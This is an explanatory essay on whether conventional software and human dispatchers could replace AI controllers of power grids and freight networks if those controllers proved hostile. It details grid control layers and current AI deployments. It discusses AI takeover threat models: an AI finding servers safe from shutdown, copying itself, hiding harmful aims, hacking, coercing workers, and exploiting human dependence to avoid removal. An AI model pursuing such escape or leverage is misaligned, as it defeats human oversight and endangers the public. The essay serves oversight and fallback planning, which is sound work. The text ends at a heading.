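# Whether conventional software and human operators could replace AI infrastructure controllers

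## The argument that dependence on AI-run infrastructure would reverse who holds leverage

Power grids and freight networks need constant operating decisions, such as how much electricity each plant should produce, which train goes first through a junction, and which lorry takes which load. Conventional software makes many of these decisions by following rules or solving equations that people wrote. Dispatchers, who direct plants, vehicles and crews from a control room, make many of the others. Some operators now give part of this work to AI controllers, which are machine-learning systems, in some cases agents built on language models, that choose or issue operating decisions for physical infrastructure. If AI controllers came to run essential services and then turned against people, they would have to be replaced, and the obvious candidates are conventional software and dispatchers.

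Suppose that a grid operator, the organisation that keeps a region's electricity supply in balance, uses an AI controller to set the output of its power plants. The operator learns that the controller is hostile, meaning that it is working towards ends that would harm the people the grid supplies. Staff can disconnect it within minutes, but something else must then set the plants' output almost at once, because a grid must produce about as much electricity as its customers are using at any moment. If nothing else can do so, staff must choose between causing a blackout and leaving a hostile system in control of the supply.

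Writers on AI risk disagree about who would hold leverage once AI runs infrastructure. Some point out that people supply the electricity, chips and repairs that AI systems need, and so can cut them off. Others expect people to depend on the AI so heavily by then that they would be afraid to do so.

### What AI systems need from people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with the writer Samuel Butler, who supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they could not exist without them. The paper's evolutionary model partly supports his view. AI systems that share the same underlying technology can fail together, and people then decide which of them to restore. As long as the systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population also means weaker AI growth, and under the model's assumptions AI never drives human numbers to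 zero. This protection ends once AI can recover from failures without human help.

AI Impacts, a research group, made the point more concretely in the post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" is short for transformative AI). The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who had likened defeat by a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that this would probably doom the AI too. Data centres depend on power grids that people run and on replacement parts from factories that people staff. The processors that run AI models last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key firms at each step, and much of the necessary knowledge is held by engineers who learned it on the job.

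AI Impacts considered four objections and replied to each. The first was that an AI might work out how to do everything by itself. AI Impacts replied that the AI would be risking its future on untested skills, even if it had robots with perfect hands, since most people have perfect hands and still find a trade hard to learn. The second was that the AI might test its skills beforehand, but people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid far more easily than they could tell whether one was lying about its goals. The third was that it might enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, but it would need the cooperation of all of them, across many countries. The fourth was that it might not care about surviving. AI Impacts replied that such an AI probably has no long-term goals, which removes much of the reason to expect it to seek power, although murder-suicide remains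 possible.

Some readers were unconvinced. One objected that an AI able to kill everybody in an instant would already have secured its independence. Another suggested that it might keep a fraction of humanity at work, find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or have enough automated industry to spend years learning to repair it. These readers do not dispute that AI systems depend on people today, but they doubt that the dependence will last or that it will require very many people.

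The post concludes that an AI with long-term goals has a reason not to kill everyone, but it does not establish that people could exploit the AI's needs by shutting off its power. Holden Karnofsky doubted that they could in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. He estimated that whoever trained the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He thought a population of that size would probably find servers safe from shutdown, for instance by recruiting people to rent them.

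### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has tried to define the end of this dependence precisely. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a set of AI systems together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them. The set is self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. Ability alone is not enough, so an AI that could run power plants through robots would not qualify if people still did the work and nobody had built the robots. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thought that such a set might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

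Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and other robots, expects self-sufficient AI to arrive decades later than Cotra does. In their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never arrives.

Lee and Cotra disagree largely about robots. Lee holds that no current machine handles objects as well as a human hand, and that a robot that goes back to the factory every week for a new elbow motor cannot replace a human body that works for decades. After visiting a firm whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements, he expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later they were not. Even with a good prototype, he would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to put 100 million or a billion affordable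 robots into service. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Manufacturers already build them by the thousand, so many might be available to an AI that could operate them well.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that chip production is already holding AI companies back, which gives them a strong reason to train AI to do the work, and that more capable systems could learn an unfamiliar task from books and by trial and error. Her forecast assumes that industry automates physical and mental work in parallel. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person doing the rest.

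That remainder matters for leverage because an AI can be very hard to cut off without being self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that AI systems now need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She wants researchers to track the number because, once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to keep the systems running. Lee doubts that it will fall so far, because the jobs are scattered across places where someone has to be present, such as a particular mine in Chile. But he accepts that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

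In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of ability in which an AI is strong enough to control people but still weak enough to gain from their labour. Bales leaves open whether the zone exists, since any AI able to dominate people might have little use for them. If it does exist, repair crews and plant engineers could be indispensable to an AI and still be unable to refuse it anything, because a strike would cut off power to their own cities.

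### How the leverage could reverse

The argument for a reversal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI controllers come to run essential services, such as electricity and freight.
2. Removing the controllers stops those services.
3. People cannot bear the stoppage long enough to restore the services by other means.
4. So people cannot credibly threaten to remove the controllers.

Leverage reverses when cutting off AI systems would harm people more than it would harm the systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) includes both losses in a bargaining model, in which people and an AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's output is proportional to its share if it has human support, but falls to a fraction *θ* of that output if it doesn't, so *θ* = 0 is complete dependence and *θ* = 1 is complete independence. An AI that cares nothing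 for people will then give up at most a share 1 − *θ* of the resources to keep their support. If it could produce 30 per cent of its output alone, it would give up at most 70 per cent of the resources. If people can also inflict a loss on it equal to a fraction *γ* of its greatest possible output, the limit rises to 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

In bargaining with AI, people are guaranteed only the welfare they would have left if the relationship broke down. Mohseni writes this as (1 − *δ*)*b*, where *b* is their welfare before AI and *δ* is the fraction of it that they would lose. They can therefore accept a peaceful deal and still end up worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni has in mind losses from fighting, or from competition for land, energy and materials. Dependence on AI-run services would add to these losses. If a country had scrapped its other means of running the grid, disconnecting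 the AI would leave it well below its old standard of living. A working substitute would reduce that loss and make *δ* smaller.

Premise 1 is a forecast that rests on ordinary motives. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC list efficiency, better decisions and lower costs as reasons infrastructure operators are drawn to AI. They also warn that models can drift over time and that safety processes can be bypassed. An operator who weighs those risks against the savings has little reason to count the loss of leverage, because society at large bears it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse.

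The conclusion depends on how people behave under pressure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes human controllers who know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to, perhaps because their organisation earns its revenue from the system, a critical service runs on it, or they have staked their reputations on it. In such a case, it is little comfort that the off switch physically works. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* makes a similar point about the mere possibility that developers could stop building dangerous AI.

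Data centres also need the grid, so an AI that let it collapse would lose any computing without its own power supply. But removing one controller may do the AI population very little harm if copies of the same model are running elsewhere, while the region that removed it loses its electricity. How much disruption people will tolerate also depends on the alternative. A city that would not accept a three-day blackout to remove a suspicious controller might accept a three-week one if the controller were killing people.

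Dependence is only one of the obstacles to switching off an AI system. A system can also gain influence faster than people react, hide its harmful aims until late, or run in so many places that it can't be shut off from any one of them. It can defend itself by hacking or persuasion, and it can copy itself to new machines. A good substitute for AI controllers on the grid would not remove any of these other obstacles. Unlike them, dependence can arise without any skill or plan on the AI's part. People create it by building on a useful system, and everyone who relies on the result then has a reason to oppose removing that system.

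Premises 2 and 3 depend on whether the AI can be replaced. Premise 2 is false if another system keeps the service going, and premise 3 is false if people can bring one into use soon enough, even if the service stops for a while. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, deny that delegation alone amounts to permanent disempowerment, since people may retain the right to decide and the means to replace what they delegated. The blog post *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that regulators require such means, as they require backup power in hospitals. Providers would plan and test in advance how to shut down a dangerous model and move its work to a weaker AI or to a system without AI. The post's initial answer is to fall back on weaker, more trustworthy AI, but it leaves most of the question to later research. Choosing a fallback is the hard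 part for a power grid, whose operators may have come to distrust AI altogether.

### Layering, replacement and the time to restore control

Whether an operator can do without an AI controller depends largely on what it kept when it installed the AI. Layering means adding AI on top of an older control system that still works and could run alone. Replacement means using AI in place of an older system or staff that the organisation then removes or leaves unmaintained. Two grid operators might use the same model to choose setpoints, the target values given to devices, such as a generator's output in megawatts. One keeps its earlier program running alongside the model and its dispatchers trained to work without it. The other has cancelled the software licence and closed the control room. The two grids look the same from outside until somebody disconnects the model. The first operator then has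 a fallback, a simpler system or manual procedure that takes over when the normal controller is gone, while the second has to build one during a blackout.

People who ask whether older methods could replace AI often confuse three questions: whether a substitute can do the task at all, how much worse it would do it, and how soon it could start. A grid that burns more fuel than necessary still works, as does a freight network that sends out half-empty lorries. But a program that would run the grid perfectly well after six months of installation would not help an operator whose customers have no power tonight.

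Substitution works if people restore control before the harm of the interruption becomes intolerable, or *T*<sub>restore</sub> < *T*<sub>intolerable</sub>. *T*<sub>restore</sub> is the time from the disconnection of the AI until something else has the service under control. *T*<sub>intolerable</sub> depends on the service, the season, and the harm that leaving the AI in place would have done. Partial service lengthens *T*<sub>intolerable</sub>, because a substitute that can supply hospitals and water pumps on the first day gives engineers longer to reconnect everyone else. The substitute can perform much worse than the AI as long as the result is bearable.

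*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) classifies losses of control over AI by their severity and by their persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. If an operator can switch to a substitute within minutes, losing control of a hostile controller would be an event of low persistence, however bad the controller's intentions.

The American military's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, shows how long it can take to pull an AI out of systems built around it. A contract dispute led to the removal, and there was no suggestion that the model was hostile. Anthropic had refused to lift restrictions on Claude's use, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon planned to finish the removal by the end of August, but in September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads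 off Anthropic by October*, was still describing a fast-tracked migration. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) put the end of the migration more than a month past the deadline. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC, put the delay at about two months and explained that Claude was built into several systems, including a platform for sorting and analysing intelligence.

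The process took about eight months, and the Pentagon turned to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI rather than older software. That delay was workable for research and intelligence analysis, partly because Claude kept working in the meantime. An operator that had to disconnect a hostile controller at once would have no such overlap, and some of the controller's tasks on a grid could not be delayed by even a minute.

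## How a power grid is controlled, from milliseconds to days

Grid operators use several layers of control that work at different speeds. Devices at power plants and substations respond within a fraction of a second, control-room staff and their software work over minutes, and planners decide days or months ahead which plants will run. The time available in each layer largely determines whether people or simpler software could replace an AI controller there.

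The fastest layers respond mainly to frequency. Large conventional generators on the same grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 Hz in most of North America. When customers use more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and it rises when customers use less. Any device connected to the grid can measure the frequency without a message from a control room.

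### Devices that work without a control room

Protective relays disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. A relay measures a local quantity, such as the current in a line or the voltage at a transformer, and compares it with a fixed limit. If the reading stays beyond the limit for a set time, the relay opens a circuit breaker. That time may be only a few hundredths of a second, which is too short for a person to react.

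Some limits do leave people time to act. Keith Bell, a power systems engineer, gives an example in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026), a report for Ofgem, the British energy regulator. An overhead line is carrying more current than it can bear indefinitely, but no more than it can bear for 20 minutes. If the operator reduces the current within that time, the line should not be damaged.

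Relays also carry out load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Britain's automatic scheme has eight stages. The first disconnects customers when frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, and the others disconnect more if it keeps falling. The scheme last operated in August 2019, in an incident that cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary by the British energy research centre UKERC.

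Generator governors are meant to prevent frequency from falling that far. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, compares them to cruise control in a car. According to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a governor measures frequency at its own generator and changes the generator's output to counteract any deviation. In a steam plant, for example, the governor lets more steam into the turbine when frequency falls. Governors act within milliseconds to seconds, much faster than any operator, and need no outside instructions.

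The size of the response depends on a setting called droop, which is the percentage change in frequency that would move a generator across its whole range of output. A 500 MW generator on a 50 Hz grid might have a droop of 5 per cent. If frequency falls by 0.1 Hz, or 0.2 per cent, the governor raises output by 0.2/5 of 500 MW, which is 20 MW. The extra output lasts only as long as frequency stays low, so governors can stop a fall but can't bring frequency all the way back to normal.

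Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. An inverter's software can imitate a governor by measuring frequency and adjusting output, as long as the plant has unused power or stored energy. People can set governors and inverters in advance, but they cannot do the devices' work by hand.

### How fast frequency can fall

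The energy stored in spinning generators gives these devices a little time. When a large plant fails, the generators that remain go on supplying its customers by giving up some of their energy of rotation, which slows them down. Engineers calculate how quickly this happens from the swing equation:

Rate of fall of frequency = Δ*P* × *f*<sub>0</sub> / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here Δ*P* is the lost power, *f*<sub>0</sub> is the normal frequency, and *S* is the combined rating of the spinning generators in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), roughly equivalent to gigawatts here. *H* is how many seconds the generators could supply their full rated output from their stored energy alone, so *H* × *S* is the total energy stored. The 2 appears because rotational energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a generator that slows by 1 per cent releases about 2 per cent of its energy.

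Suppose a grid with *f*<sub>0</sub> = 50 Hz, *H* = 4 seconds and *S* = 30 GVA loses 1.8 GW of supply. Its frequency then falls at 1.8 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.375 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would drop by 1.2 Hz in about 3.2 seconds, reaching 48.8 Hz, the level at which load shedding begins on the British grid.

The stored energy in this example is 4 × 30 = 120 GVA-seconds, which was also the minimum that Britain's grid operator, NESO, maintained when Bell reviewed its policy. The equation treats the whole grid as one machine. It also ignores the electric motors that draw less power as they slow down, so a real fall would be somewhat slower.

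A dispatcher might have only just noticed the alarm after 3.2 seconds, and the control room's software might not have reacted yet. The software depends on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers measurements from remote equipment and sends it commands. Most SCADA systems collect readings only every two to six seconds, according to NERC, so the first sign of trouble might have arrived after load shedding began.

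At this speed, only automatic local devices can replace other automatic devices. If an operator had given the work of governors or load-shedding relays to an AI controller, it would need a substitute installed, configured and powered on at the plant or substation before disconnecting the controller.

### What the control room does

Once the governors have stopped a fall in frequency, the control room has minutes rather than seconds to bring it back to normal. Remote terminal units, which are small computers at plants and substations, send readings to the control room and carry out commands from SCADA, such as opening a breaker. Staff monitor and control the grid with a set of programs called the energy management system (EMS). NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) describes several of these programs, including automatic generation control, the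 state estimator and contingency analysis.

Automatic generation control (AGC) adjusts several generators every few seconds. In an area connected to its neighbours, it starts from frequency and from the power flowing across the area's borders, and calculates the area control error (ACE). Leaving out a small correction for meter errors, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

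*B*, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, represents the area's duty to help correct frequency. In an example from NERC, an area with *B* = −50 is importing 310 MW instead of the scheduled 300 MW, while frequency is slightly high at 60.01 Hz. The first part of the formula gives −10 MW because the area is importing too much. The second adds 5 MW because the area should generate a little less when frequency is high. The result is −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more. AGC sends the generators either signals to raise or lower their output or new setpoints.

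People could do this job, but less precisely. NERC puts this layer's timescale at one to ten minutes, and its *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) counts both manual and automated dispatch as ways of doing the job. A dispatcher can read the error from a screen and telephone power plants to ask for more or less output. These adjustments would be coarser and less frequent, so the governors would have to absorb larger errors between corrections.

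Other EMS programs work out what is happening across the network. Readings arrive at slightly different moments, and some are missing or wrong. The state estimator finds the voltages and phase angles that fit the readings best, commonly by choosing the state *x* that minimises:

Σ (*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*))² / *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>²

In this sum, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is a reading, *h*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the reading expected if the grid were in state *x*, and *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the usual size of that meter's error. A reading from an unreliable meter gets less weight. The program can detect and discard a reading that is strongly inconsistent with its neighbours.

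Contingency analysis uses this estimate to simulate possible failures, such as the loss of a line or generator. It lists the failures that would overload other equipment or push voltages out of range, and dispatchers can then rearrange the flows as a precaution. Nobody could do these calculations by hand for a large grid in time to use them; a detailed model of the British network has 1,000 or more nodes. But staff could keep flows well below limits that engineers had calculated in earlier studies. That would leave a larger operating margin, the unused capacity between how a system runs and the point at which it fails, and it would usually cost more.

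If the control room is lost, relays and governors keep working from local measurements, and generators hold the last setpoints they received. This helps explain why none of the EMS failures that NERC studied between 2018 and 2020 led to a loss of customer supply. AGC, state estimation and contingency analysis need the control room, or a backup with the same data. A grid could run for a while without them, but its staff would know less about how close it was to trouble.

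### Choosing which plants run

Economic dispatch calculates how to meet demand at the lowest cost from plants that are already running. It uses demand forecasts, plant costs, and the limits of plants and power lines to produce a setpoint for each plant. Large American electricity markets repeat the calculation about every five minutes. Without the program, dispatchers could work down a list of plants from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any whose power would overload a line. They would waste some fuel and need to be more cautious on a congested network.

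In unit commitment, planners use software to decide hours or days ahead which plants to start and stop. They plan this far ahead because some large steam plants take many hours to start and are costly to run for only a short time. The software uses forecasts, start-up costs, minimum running times and the spare capacity the operator wants to produce a timetable. Without it, planners could adapt an earlier timetable and keep a few extra plants running in case they had misjudged demand.

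Outage planning determines which lines and plants can be taken out of service for maintenance over the coming weeks and months. Engineers compare requests from equipment owners with expected demand, and use network studies to check that the remaining equipment could handle another failure. They already make many of these decisions themselves. If they lost their planning software, they could postpone non-urgent work while they found another way to do the studies.

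These slower decisions also affect what the automatic devices can do later. On the evening of 27 April 2025, a generating unit in Andalusia that was due to run throughout the next day became unavailable, and another unit replaced it overnight. According to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, assessed the network in the morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The whole Iberian Peninsula lost power shortly after 12:30 that afternoon.

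### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 left more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal without electricity. It began with a rise in voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

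Some voltage controls are automatic. Generators and electronic devices called STATCOMs can change how much reactive power they absorb, and STATCOMs respond within a fraction of a second. In Spain, staff operated other controls by hand, switching lines and shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power).

In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung up and down. Spanish and French operators reduced the flow of electricity between their countries, connected more lines, and changed the settings of a direct-current link. They had several minutes to act, and their measures stopped the oscillations. But the measures also raised voltages, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

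At 12:32 voltages began to rise quickly. Large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 MW over the next 48 seconds. Under the rules at the time, these plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when output fell. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates the reduction at about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr).

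At 12:32:57 an overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. The plants behind it had also been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so voltage rose further. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed by 928 MW in several provinces within the next two seconds. Each disconnection removed more reactive power absorption and brought other plants closer to their limits.

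By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid. The alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected by 12:33:21. The last direct-current link stopped carrying power three seconds later, which was 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected.

Spanish operators still had shunt reactors available at 12:32, when about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in service, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the European grid operators' association. Staff had disconnected some reactors when voltage was low during the oscillations, and they needed time to decide on and carry out the switching. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only automatic control by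 generators, STATCOMs and direct-current links could have limited the voltage rise that quickly.

Automatic devices can also make matters worse if they have the wrong settings or face a danger their designers did not anticipate. Some plants had overvoltage relays that disconnected them earlier than the rules allowed. Load shedding worked as designed, but engineers had designed it for power shortages, and disconnecting customers does not cure excess voltage and can increase it. More stored energy in spinning generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid either, according to the panel's analysis, which UKERC quotes. This emergency was therefore different from the fall in frequency in the swing-equation example, although both leave people too little time to respond.

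The panel found no single cause of the blackout. ENTSO-E (2026) lists oscillations, weaknesses in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how operators regulate voltage, rapid cuts in output, generator disconnections, and uneven ability to stabilise the grid. None of these involves AI. The blackout is useful evidence because Spain had left part of its voltage control to people, who could not act in time once the cascade began.

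People could still have helped earlier, because operators and planners can arrange reserves of reactive power hours or years ahead, and the panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves could have prevented the cascade. The panel also recommended switching shunt reactors automatically and having renewable plants control voltage. By late October 2026, Spain had enabled 15 GW of the 32.5 GW of renewable capacity that could help control voltage, according to Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*.

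### Batteries and the move into software

As solar, wind and batteries replace steam and gas turbines, software does more of the work that spinning machinery used to do. A turbine's mass makes it resist changes in speed, but an inverter responds only if its software measures the disturbance and changes the plant's output. Citing NERC's annual review, the American Public Power Association (2026) reports that batteries in North America grew about as fast as solar in 2025 and continued to provide rapid frequency response.

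Bell argues that any kind of stored energy can stabilise a grid if there is enough of it and it can be drawn on quickly. Britain already uses batteries in this way. NESO has proposed lowering the minimum energy stored in spinning machines from 120 to 102 GVA-seconds while buying another 200 MW of fast response. In the swing-equation example, the lower minimum would mean that, without assistance, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz in about 2.7 seconds instead of 3.2, so the batteries would have slightly less time to respond but could supply more power.

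This makes the quality of the software more important. Bell recommends that NESO and the industry check the reliability of controller software and manage its updates carefully. A faulty update could cause what engineers call a common-cause failure, affecting many similar inverters at once, including those an operator was counting on as backups. If manufacturers ever put AI controllers into inverters, each inverter would need to store trusted code as a safe fallback, because a control room could not take over within a second or two.

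### Time available and possible substitutes

The more time a layer allows, the more choice an operator has about what could replace its usual controller.

| Layer | Time available | Usual controller | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays, including load shedding | Hundredths of a second to seconds; longer for some overloads | Local devices with fixed limits | Another automatic device already in place; people only for slow overloads |
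| Governors and inverter frequency controls | Milliseconds to seconds | Local controls at each plant | Other local controls, or fast batteries with power in reserve |
| Automatic voltage control | Fractions of a second to seconds | Generator controls, inverters and STATCOMs | Other automatic devices; manual switching only if voltage changes slowly |
| AGC | About 1 to 10 minutes | EMS software | A simpler program, or dispatchers instructing plants by telephone |
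| State estimation and contingency analysis | Minutes | EMS software | A backup EMS, or limits from earlier studies with larger operating margins |
| Economic dispatch | Minutes to an hour | Optimisation software | Dispatchers working from a list of plants in order of cost |
| Unit commitment | Hours to days | Optimisation software and planners | Planners adapting an earlier timetable, with extra plants running |
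| Outage planning | Weeks to months | Engineers with network-study software | The same engineers with other software, postponing work that can wait |

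## What AI systems do in grids and industrial plants in 2026

American grid operators and utilities mostly use AI for the slower parts of control, where staff forecast demand, review maintenance requests and plan hours or days ahead. In most documented cases the AI gives advice and a person or a conventional program makes the decision, but a few systems act directly on equipment. How hard an AI system would be to remove depends more on how much authority its operator has given it than on how capable it is.

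### Four degrees of authority

| Authority | What the AI does | What happens when staff disconnect it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Supplies forecasts or recommendations | People or conventional software go on deciding, with less information |
| Setpoints within limits | Chooses setpoints, while another system blocks any that break fixed limits | The limits stay in force, but something else must choose the setpoints |
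| Direct control with a fallback | Sends commands that nobody has to approve | A simpler controller or trained staff take over |
| Sole control | Sends commands that nothing else is ready to send | Equipment stops, or keeps its last settings, until somebody builds a substitute |

The argument for a leverage reversal holds only if AI systems come to have sole control of essential services, or if the fallbacks fail when staff try to use them. Wrong advice from an AI system can still do harm, but an operator can switch off an advisory system without interrupting the supply.

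Product descriptions are a poor guide to how much authority an AI system has. Software firms often call an agent "autonomous" because it starts work without being asked, even if a person must approve everything it proposes. The best-documented AI agents in the American grid industry work this way.

### California's outage reviews

The California ISO runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Companies must send it a request before taking a generator or power line out of service for maintenance, and its staff check whether the grid could manage without the equipment. It receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. These reviews take about 40 hours of analysts' time per outage day, according to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid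 Operations*, an account of a 2026 engineering conference. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which built the AI.

Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how staff handled outage requests before the pilot. They read each request, including any free-form notes, and searched the records for similar outages. They found the relevant operating procedures among hundreds of documents, entered figures into the grid software, and ran calculations to estimate the effect on the network.

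OATI's system, Genie, divides this work among several agents. In the pilot, one agent picked out important terms from the requests, using the California ISO's dictionary, and flagged possible discrepancies. Another compared each request with past outages by equipment and location. Others combined the results into a nightly summary for the transmission, generation and reliability teams. The later production version also has an agent that answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and another that monitors critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change.

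Each night the system analyses more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks how each outage is modelled and how it might affect the market, and compares it with earlier cases. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation when they start work and have the final authority to accept or reject it. The system therefore only advises, although OATI describes some of the agents as autonomous.

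It would be a mistake to conclude that eight minutes of computing has replaced 40 hours of work. The eight minutes cover the automatic checks, after which people still review the requests. Khuhro gives no figure for the hours saved. But the 40 hours do give a ceiling on how many extra staff the California ISO would need if it went back to manual review:

- 40 hours a day is five analysts working eight-hour shifts.
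- If the work continues every day of the year and each analyst works 220 days, covering those five posts takes 5 × 365 / 220, or about eight people.

Eight trained analysts are few for an organisation of this size, but OATI consulted more than 200 of its staff while designing the pilot, so knowledge of the old process was widespread in 2025. If too few analysts were available on the first day, managers could prioritise urgent repairs and postpone routine maintenance. *T*<sub>restore</sub> might be a single shift, while *T*<sub>intolerable</sub> would be at least several days, because most equipment can run a little longer before its next service.

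The system shows staff how much spare generating capacity each area in the western region has, which they could not previously see at a glance. They would lose this view if they removed the AI, but they ran the grid without it until recently.

Dependence on the supplier is a more serious difficulty. OATI provides both Genie and the conventional outage-management software in which it runs, and hosts Genie's models in its own data centres. The California ISO could disconnect the agents and keep the conventional software if it distrusted the agents alone, but it might have to do without both if it suspected that the agents had tampered with OATI's other systems.

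Nearly all the details come from OATI, although Khuhro attributes the results to a California ISO speaker at the conference. California ISO's own review of 2025 is more modest, describing the project as a pilot for managing planned outages. A senior adviser at the operator, quoted by Latitude Media, was cautiously optimistic but did not want to "overhype it".

### Forecasts and control-room assistants

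Forecasting is a more common use of AI than reviewing outages, and it can save a lot of money. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings of $20 million from dispatch optimisation and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. NextEra is one of the largest American power companies, and Santee Cooper is a utility owned by the state of South Carolina. The hourly figure presumably describes a few hours when demand or prices moved sharply, since forecasting alone would save $876 million a year at that rate.

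Santee Cooper was still at an early stage with some of these tools. On the same day as Larson's article, DiGangi (2026) reported in *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* that the utility "plans to use" AI for weather, demand and financial planning.

A forecast is only advice, but conventional software may act on it before anyone has looked at it closely. If an AI model underestimates tomorrow evening's demand by 1,000 MW, the unit commitment software may leave two 500 MW plants switched off, even though it is working correctly. Without the model, the utility would still have that software, older statistical forecasts and records of similar days. But it would need to keep more plants in reserve to allow for larger forecast errors, and so would lose some or all of the savings from using the model.

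Other AI tools help staff interpret what is happening on the grid now. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for control-room staff. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the American national laboratory NLR, lists forecasting, predicting outages, training staff and recognizing unusual patterns as uses of AI. None of these uses requires the AI to send commands.

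EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, demonstrated several such tools in March 2026 (EPRI 2026). Its alarm assistant, aLLarMa, lets an operator ask in plain English which alarms concern voltage, or which keep switching on and off. A recent update added "basic suggested actions". The language model is kept separate from the operational data, and a utility can run the whole program on its own computers. Without aLLarMa, operators would still see the original alarms on their screens, but they would take longer to sort through hundreds of them in an emergency.

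EPRI's planning assistant, Raphson, does more of the work itself. An engineer sets an objective and approves a plan, and a group of agents then runs simulations, fixes simple errors in the models and writes a report. EPRI is also experimenting with an agent that checks how protective relays work together and updates their settings. Even if it did nothing during a fault, this agent could determine how a relay responded, through a setting that an engineer had approved months earlier. Removing the agent would leave its settings in place, and engineers would have to check its past work with other software.

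The use of AI for unit commitment is at an earlier stage. From November 2025 to March 2026, EPRI ran a competition to test whether AI could make these calculations faster without making them less accurate. Participants used AI to reproduce the results of conventional scheduling software on data from the Irish grid, with the software's results serving as the correct answers.

### Choosing setpoints within limits

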